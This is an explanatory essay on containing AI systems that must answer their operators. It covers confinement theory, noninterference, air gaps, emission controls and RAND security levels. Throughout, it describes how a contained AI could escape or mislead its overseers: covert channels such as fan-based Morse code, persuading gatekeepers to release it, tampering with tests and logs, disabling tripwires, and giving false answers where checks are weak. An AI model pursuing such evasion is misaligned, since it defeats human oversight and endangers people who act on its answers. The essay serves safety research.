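# What it means to contain an AI system that must communicate with its operators

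## What does it mean to contain a system that has to answer its operators?

Containment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting its effects to those its operators have authorised. The operators are the people entitled to give the system questions or tasks and to read its output. Older texts also use "confinement" and "boxing", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all three terms as synonyms. In the glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), "confinement" covers only measures built into the system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions, while "containment" also covers measures taken elsewhere in the world. The wider sense matters because many of an AI system's effects occur far from its hardware, through people who have read its answers.

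The difficulty of containing an AI system starts with its need to communicate with its operators. A channel is any route by which the system's state can affect something outside it, or the reverse. Operators need at least one channel in each direction, for questions and for answers. For decades this was mostly a theoretical worry about future machines, but it has become a practical one for AI companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes containment, along with monitoring and alignment (giving a system the aims its developers intend), among the safeguards the company set out to strengthen at every stage of training after some of its systems got past their barriers.

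### Lampson's confinement problem

The classic statement of the problem, Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), concerns ordinary software. In it, a customer runs somebody else's program, the "service", on his own confidential data. Lampson assumed that the customer had already restricted which files the service could open. The service might still fail to perform as advertised, or it might leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson set the first danger aside because he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and because a customer with wrong results at least has evidence with which to claim restitution. A leak, however, usually leaves no sign. He called preventing leaks the confinement problem.

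He listed the ways he could think of for data to get out and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. Some are hard to recognise as storage. Many operating systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service that is only allowed to read a file can therefore send one bit by either holding the file open or leaving it free, and an outside program can receive that bit by trying to open the file for writing.

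Legitimate channels are those the service needs for its proper business, and Lampson's example is the bill. The service's owner must receive a copy, and the amount can encode information about the customer's data. Suppose any of the 256 whole-dollar totals from $100 to $355 would look plausible. Each bill can then carry log₂ 256 = 8 bits, about one character of text. If a customer is billed on each of 250 working days, the bills can leak up to 2,000 bits a year, enough for a few sentences. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take stronger measures.

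Covert channels carry information although nobody designed them to. For example, a service that alternates between heavy computation and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program running at the same time can observe the change. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can send a message through it reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

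Lampson then asked which rules would close these channels. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, or it could collect data and hand them over when its owner next ran it. If it keeps none, it can be confined by *total isolation*, which means it may not call any other program. This rule is impractical because even asking the operating system for a file is a call, and a program makes some calls without any explicit instruction, such as when the operating system divides the processor's time among programs. *Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and any others as long as they are confined too. The customer must then trust the operating system above all, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

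For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, under which the customer determines everything that enters them. The customer writes the bill from published prices, and the owner is protected by the right to refuse the job, much as a supplier can refuse a purchase order. He combined this with *enforcement*, under which the operating system makes the program's covert effects match what the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. Because this can be inefficient, a customer who will accept some leakage can instead limit the capacity of the covert channels, which is the greatest rate, in bits, at which a channel can reliably carry information.

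The easier alternative assumes that a small leak does little harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, disputes this for programs that can reason about what their signals will achieve. He supposes that the customer cannot compute the bill herself and can check only that it looks roughly right. Her only remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. Nothing directs an ordinary program to use those few bits for the most damaging fact in her file. But two reasoning programs with enough shared background knowledge can each work out which fact that is, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan, without communicating about it. The bill then has to carry only a yes or a no. The argument is theoretical and depends on there being a short, damaging fact that both programs would pick out. If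 the harm would come from leaking the bulk of the record, a limit on bits still protects her.

### What changes with an AI system

Lampson's confinement problem concerns leaks to third parties. The customer can safely read whatever the service returns, even if it repeats all of his data, because the data were already his. An AI system's output can't be assumed safe for its operator to read, because the system may affect the world through the operator.

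Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI model to check its design for a road bridge. The model runs on a single server in a locked room, with no network connection. An operator carries in the drawings and load calculations, loads them onto the server and asks whether the design is sound. The operator then takes the answer to the engineers, who either build the bridge or revise the design. In Lampson's terms the system is almost perfectly confined, because the firm's data reach nobody else. Yet if the system wrongly answers that the design is sound, people may die on the bridge, and the error will have reached the engineers through a channel the firm set up on purpose.

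Lampson would have classed a wrong answer about a bridge as a service that does not perform as advertised, a danger he set aside. A critic could say that it still belongs there, since a faulty pocket calculator can also bring down a bridge and nobody says the calculator has escaped. The objection has some force, but Lampson set the danger aside because the customer would have evidence and could seek restitution, which is little comfort after a bridge has collapsed. Schroeder de Witt's distinction also matters here. A broken calculator makes errors regardless of their consequences, and routine checks will catch many of them. A system able to choose its answers for their effects could give wrong ones only where the checks are weak, and it would need only a single bit to answer a yes-or-no question about a bridge wrongly.

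The old rules also don't transfer easily. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement as minimum requirements for confining an advanced AI system. Masking, for example, covers only what reaches outsiders if read literally, so it doesn't restrict the system's answer about the bridge. If the firm extends masking to that answer, somebody has to determine beforehand what the system will reply, and a firm that can do that doesn't need the system.

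Later writers most often start from the definition of containment given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He took up a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had himself called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) framed the task as keeping an AI system in an enclosure so that nothing passes in or out, by the intended interface or by a covert channel, without the permission of whoever is in charge of the enclosure. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he gave the example of a system that controls a processor's cooling fan and could use it as a covert channel to send Morse code.

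Unlike Lampson's definition, Yampolskiy's covers information going in as well as coming out, and it protects the outside world rather than one customer's data. But it still governs only exchanges of information, not their results. The firm authorised the exchange in which the system called the bridge sound, so the definition is satisfied even though the firm never authorised the collapse. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a stricter, mathematical definition that has the same gap. It counts a machine as contained only if neither its computation nor its output encodes or entails a leak of classified information. This rule covers the output itself, which Lampson's did not, but a system can falsely call a bridge sound without leaking any classified information.

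James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy added a second aim in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on testing AI systems of human-level ability or above. A container should prevent harm, and it should also keep observers' view of the system accurate. In the later guidelines, Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for testing a system until its developers can give it more dependable safety properties, and a test is worthless if the system can alter the result. An air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection, does not prevent such tampering. The bridge server has one, but a system running on it might still tamper with the monitoring software or with the record of its earlier answers, which the firm relies on when deciding how far to trust the next one. Even a perfect record shows only that the system answered "sound", so the engineers still have to find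 out whether the bridge will stand.

The server in the locked room is an example of an oracle, an AI system whose only intended way of acting is to answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A system counts as an oracle because of how it can affect the outside world, however it is built. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies* notes that even an AI with a body would qualify if it lived inside a closed space and could affect the world beyond only through questions. An agent, by contrast, carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It could order the steel itself, while an oracle could only tell the engineers that the design is sound and leave the ordering to them.

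### Physical, informational and social containment

People who call an AI system "contained" may be making quite different claims about it, and the bridge example helps to separate them.

Physical containment limits the machine's connections, emissions, power and ability to move matter, for example by keeping it in a locked room or leaving out the network cable. Most people picture this kind of containment first. John Danaher, discussing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), compares it to literal boxing, in which the builders put the AI in a container and let it act on the world only through a chosen set of devices.

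Informational containment limits what information passes into and out of the system, how much, and to whom. Yampolskiy's definition is informational, and in the survey of AI safety for language models, confinement likewise means strictly controlling what crosses the boundary as well as physically restricting the system. In the bridge example, the firm might load only the drawings, permit only the replies "sound" and "unsound", and let one named operator read them.

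Social containment limits what people do for the system or because of what it tells them. *AI Boxing*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place, comes close to this idea when it names two challenges: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing its keepers to let it out. The keeper in that scenario, called a gatekeeper, can widen the system's access but is instructed not to. But releasing the system is only one thing people might do for it or because of what it says. Engineers might also pour concrete because it told them a design was sound.

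A system can be contained in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the firm keeps its isolated server but lets the system write reports of any length, which the operator copies to a drive and circulates around the office. The physical barriers are unchanged, but the firm has almost no informational containment left. Or suppose the model runs on rented computers connected to the internet, behind a filter that passes one word per question. The intended channel is very narrow, but the machine is barely isolated, so containment depends entirely on the software being secure. Even with both the locked room and the one-word reply, a firm that builds whatever the system says is sound has no social containment.

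A firm could also do the reverse. It could allow a networked machine and long reports, but forbid construction until a second group of engineers, who have not seen the system's answer, has checked the design with its own calculations. A wrong answer about the bridge would then probably set the firm back some weeks. The rule would not restrict what else the system might do over the network connection.

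The three senses also depend on one another unequally. Engineers can still fail to check the design even when the walls are strong and the channel is narrow. But an operator who plugs in a network cable after reading a persuasive report undoes the physical containment in a few seconds, and with it most of the control over what passes in and out.

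## Why can a useful system not be sealed completely?

The simplest protection against an AI system's answers would be a seal so tight that nothing the system does affects anyone. An operator who never receives a report can't be persuaded by it to plug in a network cable. Computer science defines such a seal exactly, and applying that definition to the bridge server shows why no firm would want one.

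### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, used the term noninterference for the case where nothing a program does can change what an observer later sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, defines noninterference for a machine that changes state as users and programs act on it. Each action belongs to a "domain", such as one user or one program, and a policy lists which domains may influence which others.

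To see whether the machine obeys the policy, take any sequence of actions α and delete every action by a domain that may not influence the observer v. Rushby calls this deletion purging. The observer then performs an action a of her own and reads the output. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

where s₀ is the starting state and "run" gives the state the machine reaches after a sequence of actions. In words, the observer gets the same output whether or not the forbidden actions ever took place.

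Older definitions of security listed which files each program could read or write. Rushby objects that a system can satisfy such rules and still be obviously insecure. For example, Lampson's service follows them when it signals by holding a file open, because it only reads a file it has permission to read. Noninterference rules this out, because whether an outside program can open the same file depends on what the service did.

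Nobody can test every possible sequence of actions, but an "unwinding theorem", also due to Goguen and Meseguer, lets engineers check actions one at a time. They first group together the machine's states that look identical to the observer. They then have to show that states in the same group always give her the same outputs, that an action applied to two states in the same group produces states that still look alike to her, and that no forbidden action moves the machine into a different group. Engineers can use these conditions to prove that a real system isolates two users from each other.

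Suppose the bridge firm applies the rule to its server and names the operator as an observer whom the AI system may not influence. Her screen must then look the same as it would if everything the system did were deleted. It can display the drawings, because she loaded them herself. But it can't display the system's verdict, which would be deleted along with the computation that produced it, so she learns nothing new about the bridge.

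### What an answer is worth

Decision theory puts a number on that loss. Suppose a firm must choose an action a without knowing the true state of affairs θ, and the resulting cost is C(a, θ). Without an answer, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. With an answer r, it can choose the best action for each answer it might receive. The value of the answer is the difference:

V = minₐ E[C(a, θ)] − Eᵣ[ minₐ E[C(a, θ) | r] ]

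If r is independent of θ, hearing r doesn't change any of the firm's expectations. The two terms are then equal, so V is zero and a perfectly sealed system is worth nothing to the firm.

Suppose the bridge design is sound with probability 0.9. A collapse costs 100, rejecting the design costs 5 whether or not it was sound, and building a sound bridge costs nothing. Without an answer from the system, building has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the firm should reject the design and pay 5. If the system always answers truthfully, the firm builds the bridge when the design is sound and rejects the design otherwise. This has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the answer is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

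This takes very little information. The firm's uncertainty beforehand is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which is less than one bit because the firm already expects to hear "sound". A system that inverts every answer sends exactly as much information, but if the firm believes it, the firm rejects the sound designs and builds the unsound ones, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5.

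| The system's reply, which the firm believes | Information about the design | What the firm does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0 bits | Rejects every design | 5 |
| Always true | 0.47 bits | Builds only sound designs | 0.5 |
| Always "sound" | 0 bits | Builds every design | 10 |
| Always inverted | 0.47 bits | Builds only unsound designs | 14.5 |

The formula assumes that the firm knows how the answers relate to the facts. Under that assumption, V can never be negative, because the firm can always ignore an answer. If the firm knew that the system inverted its answers, it would reverse each one and pay only 0.5. The losses come from trusting answers that don't deserve it, so a system that always answers "sound" can double the firm's expected cost while conveying nothing about the design.

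Suppose the firm thinks the system is truthful with probability t and otherwise inverts every answer. Following its answers then has an expected cost of 0.5t + 14.5(1 − t), which is less than the 5 it costs to reject the design only if t is more than about 0.68. If a collapse cost 10,000 instead of 100, a truthful answer would still save the firm 4.5, because the firm could still reject the design for 5. But following an inverted answer would have an expected cost of 1,004.5, so the firm would need to be more than 99.5% sure that the system is truthful before following the same one-word reply.

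The damage depends on the stakes and hardly at all on the number of bits, so a limit on capacity like Lampson's can't make a yes-or-no answer about a bridge safe to act on. If the firm narrows the channel any further, it blocks truthful answers too.

### Observation as a channel

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing AI systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. Ideally nothing would leak out of the simulation, but he called such a leakproof system impossible or pointless, because a system has to affect us somehow to be of any use or interest. At the very least we have to observe it, which passes information from its world into ours.

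Chalmers's argument covers systems that nobody asks anything. Suppose the firm's engineers never query the bridge server and only watch a graph of its processor load to decide whether to keep it running. The system's behavior still affects their decision, and a system that could predict what they were looking for could produce a reassuring graph. Chalmers thought that a vastly superhuman system with access to human texts could model its observers well enough to get them to release it, even without a conversation. He concluded that such a system would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for earlier, weaker systems, because this was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

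A seal would also defeat the purpose of testing, because developers need to read logs of what a system did. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that above some level of intelligence, even the logs need careful handling. Noninterference would make the logs perfectly safe to read, but they would no longer contain any record of what the system did.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a more practical objection years earlier. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely use their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could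 surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a prisoner who waited one outside day for a reply would have more than 2,700 years to plan the next message.

The thought experiment is persuasive about free-form advice but less so about one-word replies. A prisoner who can say only "sound" or "unsound" gains little from another thousand years of planning, because there are still only two possible messages. That restriction would make escape through advice much harder, but it wouldn't prevent a false "sound", which takes no planning.

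Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. This objection applies equally to barriers outside the machine.

### Bounding what cannot be sealed

These arguments rule out a perfect seal, but a necessary channel can still have limits. Rushby precisely defines one such limit, which he calls channel control. The policy allows influence between two domains only through a named intermediary.

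His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they are sent over a network. Messages arrive in readable form on one side, which he calls Red, and leave from the other, called Black. The text of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address goes through a separate bypass because the network must be able to read it to deliver the message. Red has to interfere with Black for anything to leave the device, but the policy allows this only through the encryption unit or the bypass. In another example, information from top-secret files may reach people with a lower clearance only through a trusted "downgrader".

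Even this limited promise was hard to formalise. Goguen and Meseguer's original method was incorrect, as they later recognised. An earlier technique removed the intended channels on paper and then proved that the remaining parts were isolated from one another, but it had a subtle flaw. Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition, which takes into account everything that happens after an action. Under this definition, something done on the Red side may affect Black only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. Rushby argues that their accompanying unwinding theorem was wrong and offers another, with a computer-checked proof.

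The bridge firm could adopt the same kind of policy by letting the system's answer reach the builders only through the second group of engineers. But Rushby's mathematics covers only the route that information takes, and he treats what an intermediary must do as a separate problem. An encryption unit's job is fairly easy to specify, but it is much harder to say what the engineers must do to catch a false answer about a bridge.

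Suppose, though, that the engineers catch nine out of ten unsound designs that reach them, never reject a sound one and charge nothing. With a system that inverts every answer, the firm's expected cost falls from 14.5 to 5.95. The false "unsound" replies still cost it 4.5, but few bad bridges get built. The check also makes the system less useful. With the check but no AI system, the firm would expect to pay 1.45, so a truthful system saves it only 0.95 per design, compared with 4.5 without the check. The figures also assume that the engineers' oversights are independent of the system's choices. A system that could predict which faults they would miss might answer falsely only about those.

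### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment measures by how much they reduce a system's usefulness. A measure is "light" if it adds little overhead, comparable to that of developing and using a software library. It is "medium" if it noticeably reduces the system's performance or makes it harder to develop, and "heavy" if it severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. An off-button within easy reach adds almost no overhead. At the other end of the scale, restricting the output to a few multiple-choice questions would stop a system from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much harder to use and study. The bridge server's one-word reply is this kind of restriction.

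The scale rates measures by how burdensome they are, so a heavy measure isn't necessarily effective. The paper describes heavy measures as a possible "gold standard" because some of them may allow theoretical guarantees against particular weaknesses. But it criticizes earlier work for concentrating on them when they seemed too burdensome for competing projects to adopt. The bridge figures illustrate this competitive pressure. If containment costs the firm 4 per design, a truthful system saves it only 0.5, while a rival without containment saves 4.5. If containment costs more than 4.5 per design, the firm would do better to switch the system off.

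In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues thought that most research needed only light containment and would probably adopt only that. They did not expect light containment to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. That leaves medium containment, and they knew of no work to identify its most effective and feasible measures. In their later guidelines, they added that a burdensome container can fail even when no rival is involved. If it interferes with researchers' tools, the researchers may break something essential to its security to get their work done.

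Competition doesn't always push companies toward less containment. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* says that Microsoft's customers would happily accept average intelligence with superhuman reliability, so a company selling to them might not lose much by restricting its systems. Companies also paused some of their AI training in 2026, which shows that they will sometimes accept a serious disadvantage for a while. A law requiring the same containment of every company would remove much of the advantage of operating without it, as regulation does for nuclear power.

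### What containment is for

Writers who agree that a perfect seal is out of reach still disagree about what an imperfect one can accomplish.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues want containment only for testing. They hope eventually for a system that learns what people value and helps, or at least doesn't resist, when its creators correct its faults. Such a system would not need a container, but they think developers are very unlikely to get both properties right at the first attempt. The container is meant to make the failed attempts survivable. However, they acknowledge that testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be dangerous.

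In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom treats limits on what a system can do as a supplement to giving it good motives. He suggests installing tripwires, which monitor the system and shut it down if it seems to be behaving dangerously. A system in full control of its own hardware might remove them. Babcock and colleagues therefore argue that tripwires need containment, with internal barriers that stop the system from disabling them or learning how they work. On this view, containment protects the other safeguards while people work on giving the system good motives.

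Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, although he co-wrote both papers on containers. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and describes limits on its abilities as "at best temporary". In the preprint, *On Controllability of AI*, he wrote that for dangers to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety." He criticises researchers for assuming that the control problem is solvable without showing that it is, when computer scientists normally check first that a problem doesn't belong to an unsolvable class. His argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and he accepts that people can fully control a simple noughts-and-crosses program.

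This last step seems too strong. People would have good reason to want a measure that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1%, even though it would leave them far from safe. We can also infer little from Yampolskiy's worst case about the less capable systems that Babcock and colleagues mainly intend their containers for.

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) agrees that containment will eventually fail and concludes that people should ration their use of the system. If each use has an independent probability p of disaster, the chance of n uses without disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Turchin imagines asking an oracle 1,000 questions, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic error. The chance of avoiding all such errors is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 questions, it falls to about 37%.

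He compares the arrangement to a nuclear power station, which keeps a chain reaction at a steady level instead of trying to control an explosion. A few answers might be enough to solve some very hard problems, and he suggests asking the oracle to help turn a task into one that a narrower program can handle. For instance, it could write a program that searches for life-extending drugs, so that people need to run the oracle only once. But that single use would produce a large piece of software, which could do far more harm than one wrong word about a bridge.

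The calculation also treats every question as equally risky, but a system that can choose its moment might answer 999 questions correctly and wait for the one that mattered. Turchin himself says that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would be unsafe to run even once. Rationing doesn't suit a commercial product either. If a company's system answers a million questions a day, the risk per question must be below about 1 in 3.5 billion for a 90% chance of a year without disaster.

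Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks containment has to come before alignment, according to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports a January 2026 post in which he distinguished the two. He described containment as the ability to restrict a system's agency and enforce limits on it, and compared alignment without such limits to "asking nicely". In Microsoft AI's late 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met could reassure him about how to do it.

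One argument for his order of priorities is that people can build up containment gradually. A barrier that holds for a year gives researchers a year to work on the system's motives, whereas a powerful system with nearly the right motives might still do something terrible. The argument works only if the barrier holds long enough and developers use that time to work on motives rather than to build a more capable system.

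Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft describes the models as contained, aligned and subordinate, and Microsoft accepts a narrower system in return for staying in control. The models must not resist correction or shutdown, and must fail a task rather than break a rule. But Suleyman told Reuters that the company will use the code to train its models (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, The Indian Express). By his own distinction, these rules are mainly a form of alignment, because they depend on the model having learned to follow them, while containment would have to hold even if it hadn't.

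## How far can the machine itself be isolated?

The main appeal of physical containment is that it doesn't depend on training having made the system obedient. A missing network cable keeps the system offline either way. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered physical security the easy part of the problem and simple, inert barriers the safest. Unlike a concrete wall, a motorised door may run software and accept commands, which gives a clever system something to attack.

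### Barriers around the server

The bridge firm's server already has an air gap. Without a network connection, the system can't copy itself to another computer, email a supplier or order steel, and outsiders can't break in remotely. Unplugging the cable achieves little if the server also has a wireless card, so the firm must remove any radio hardware and keep phones and laptops out of the room.

Even without a transmitter, a running computer gives off faint radio waves that vary with what it is computing, and someone nearby may be able to pick them up. Protection against this, known by the US government code name TEMPEST, includes enclosures that block radio waves and equipment that conditions the power supply. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI data centres against the most capable states, calls for both, along with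 shielded racks for the computers that run the most sensitive models.

A system that controls motors, valves or locks can act on the world without communicating with anyone. The firm should therefore run the room's cooling, doors and fire suppression from separate controllers that the AI system can't reach. Denying the AI system control of physical equipment barely limits a server that checks drawings, but it would defeat the purpose of a system meant to run a factory.

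A power cut-off stops everything on the machine, including faults that nobody has understood. It should interrupt the electricity supply directly, because a shutdown command relies on software that the system might have altered. But *The AGI Containment Problem* warns against assuming that people can always switch a system off, because a system that understands its situation might find ways to prevent this. It could, for example, avoid giving anyone a reason to cut the power. Cutting the power also can't take back an answer that the engineers have already read.

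Switching a machine off leaves its stored data in place. Some of this is firmware, the software inside components such as disk drives, which can survive a wipe of the main disk. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy therefore want testers to be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test, and would never give the system the access needed to rewrite firmware. A clean reset also stops the system from leaving itself notes between tests or reading deleted files that haven't been overwritten. If the testers also control every source of randomness, they can repeat a run exactly and study any odd behaviour.

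### Where isolation fails

The most ordinary weakness of an air gap is that it is inconvenient. *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems. At the bridge firm, an engineer tired of carrying drawings to the server might run a cable to the office network for an afternoon. Babcock and colleagues add in their later guidelines that the action that releases a system can look harmless, especially to a non-expert who doesn't see why plugging something in would matter.

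Emissions are a slower route. Researchers have shown that computers with no network connection can send signals to a nearby receiver, mostly at speeds between a few bits an hour and a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a page of 2,000 characters takes about 16 seconds, but a one-terabyte file takes about 250 years. Emissions could therefore leak a password or a short message long before they leaked a large model.

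The technology to prevent these emissions exists, but Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy found in 2016 that it was used mainly by the military. That seems to have changed little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

Babcock and colleagues don't rely on an air gap alone, because it can't stop the system from tampering with its own tests. The operators might even conclude from false results that isolation was no longer necessary.

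Despite these objections, physical security may still be the easy part, because engineers know how to build a shielded room, whereas nobody yet knows how to give a machine reliably good motives. But operators must maintain the barriers and stay disciplined for as long as the machine runs, and a single shortcut can undo them.

### Air-gapped models in use

Governments already run advanced AI models on isolated networks. In May 2024, Microsoft deployed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, on a cloud not connected to the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the company spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The service still needed testing and accreditation when it went live.

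Microsoft's model was static, so it could read the files it received but not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the government didn't want the model to learn from users' questions and later reveal what it had learned. This resembles Lampson's rule that a confined program must not keep any memory between calls.

Google then made its Gemini models generally available in August 2025 on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' own buildings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that customers could run on their own premises. Google Cloud says that the US government has authorised the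 air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret missions. By April 2026, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* listed Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services covered by a Defense Department authorisation for classified work.

The air gap in these products surrounds a whole network, so a model inside it may still have many connections. In theory, about 10,000 people could use Microsoft's service. The bridge server, with one operator in a locked room, is far more isolated.

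Customers also buy air-gapped AI systems mainly to protect their own secrets. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI on grounds of data sovereignty, security and privacy, which is close to Lampson's original problem. An intelligence analyst on an air-gapped network can still read a wrong answer and act on it.

### What still crosses the gap

Questions and answers have to cross the boundary, and so does much else. Google's documentation describes this traffic in unusual detail.

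Software goes in on portable drives. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download it on a connected computer, carry it across and check that the file hasn't changed on the way. For the smaller, portable version of the product, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes carrying updates across the same way, on a USB drive. These updates can replace the operating systems and the firmware. A digital signature shows that an update came from Google, but not that it is free of mistakes.

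Logs may leave the machine when something breaks. Google Cloud's *Supportability* describes how customers can bundle logs and settings into a "snapshot" and send it to Google's support staff. Before they do, a tool removes names, network addresses and other sensitive words, and warns of any that may remain. The tool is designed to protect the customer's secrets from outsiders, so it would probably miss a message that an AI system had hidden in ordinary-looking log entries.

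Technicians enter and leave the data centre to repair hardware, and the support arrangements can take account of their nationality and require clearance for each visit. Even without a drive, they could carry out any information small enough to remember. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, says a leading model is impossible to memorise because it is terabytes in size. But RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind a model can leave through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The bridge server's verdict is a single word, so the operator can also remember it and take it out.

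### RAND's security levels

The best-known way to rate how well AI hardware is isolated comes from research on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

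| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the physical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders | Guarded or locked data centres; sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage for weights; protection against the simplest attacks on emissions | 4 |
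| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL5 puts security well ahead of convenience. For example, if a critical service breaks, staff are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of shortcut that Babcock and colleagues worried about.

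RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years.

The levels measure protection against thieves, which overlaps with containment but isn't the same. If thieves can't take the weights out through a network, the model will also find it hard to send out a copy of itself that way. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. They think the defences against it are largely the same as those against hostile states, but their first draft has no measures specific to it. A system can also mislead its operator with a single answer, which is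 far less data than the terabytes a thief has to move.

### Where the leading companies stand

In *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) described a task force that aimed to give US laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the task force's draft standard had a target of 2028 or 2029, when a laboratory that had prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit their companies to anything. The draft focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

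The companies' actual security appears to be some way below this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them broadly at SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The SL3 figure is an outside estimate and so weaker evidence than an audit, but it fits the state of the standards. The agenda for a 2026 workshop by NIST, the US standards agency, still had separate talks on a standard for SL3 and on the draft for SL5. In July 2026, NIST published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and security gaps at data centres for training and running models.

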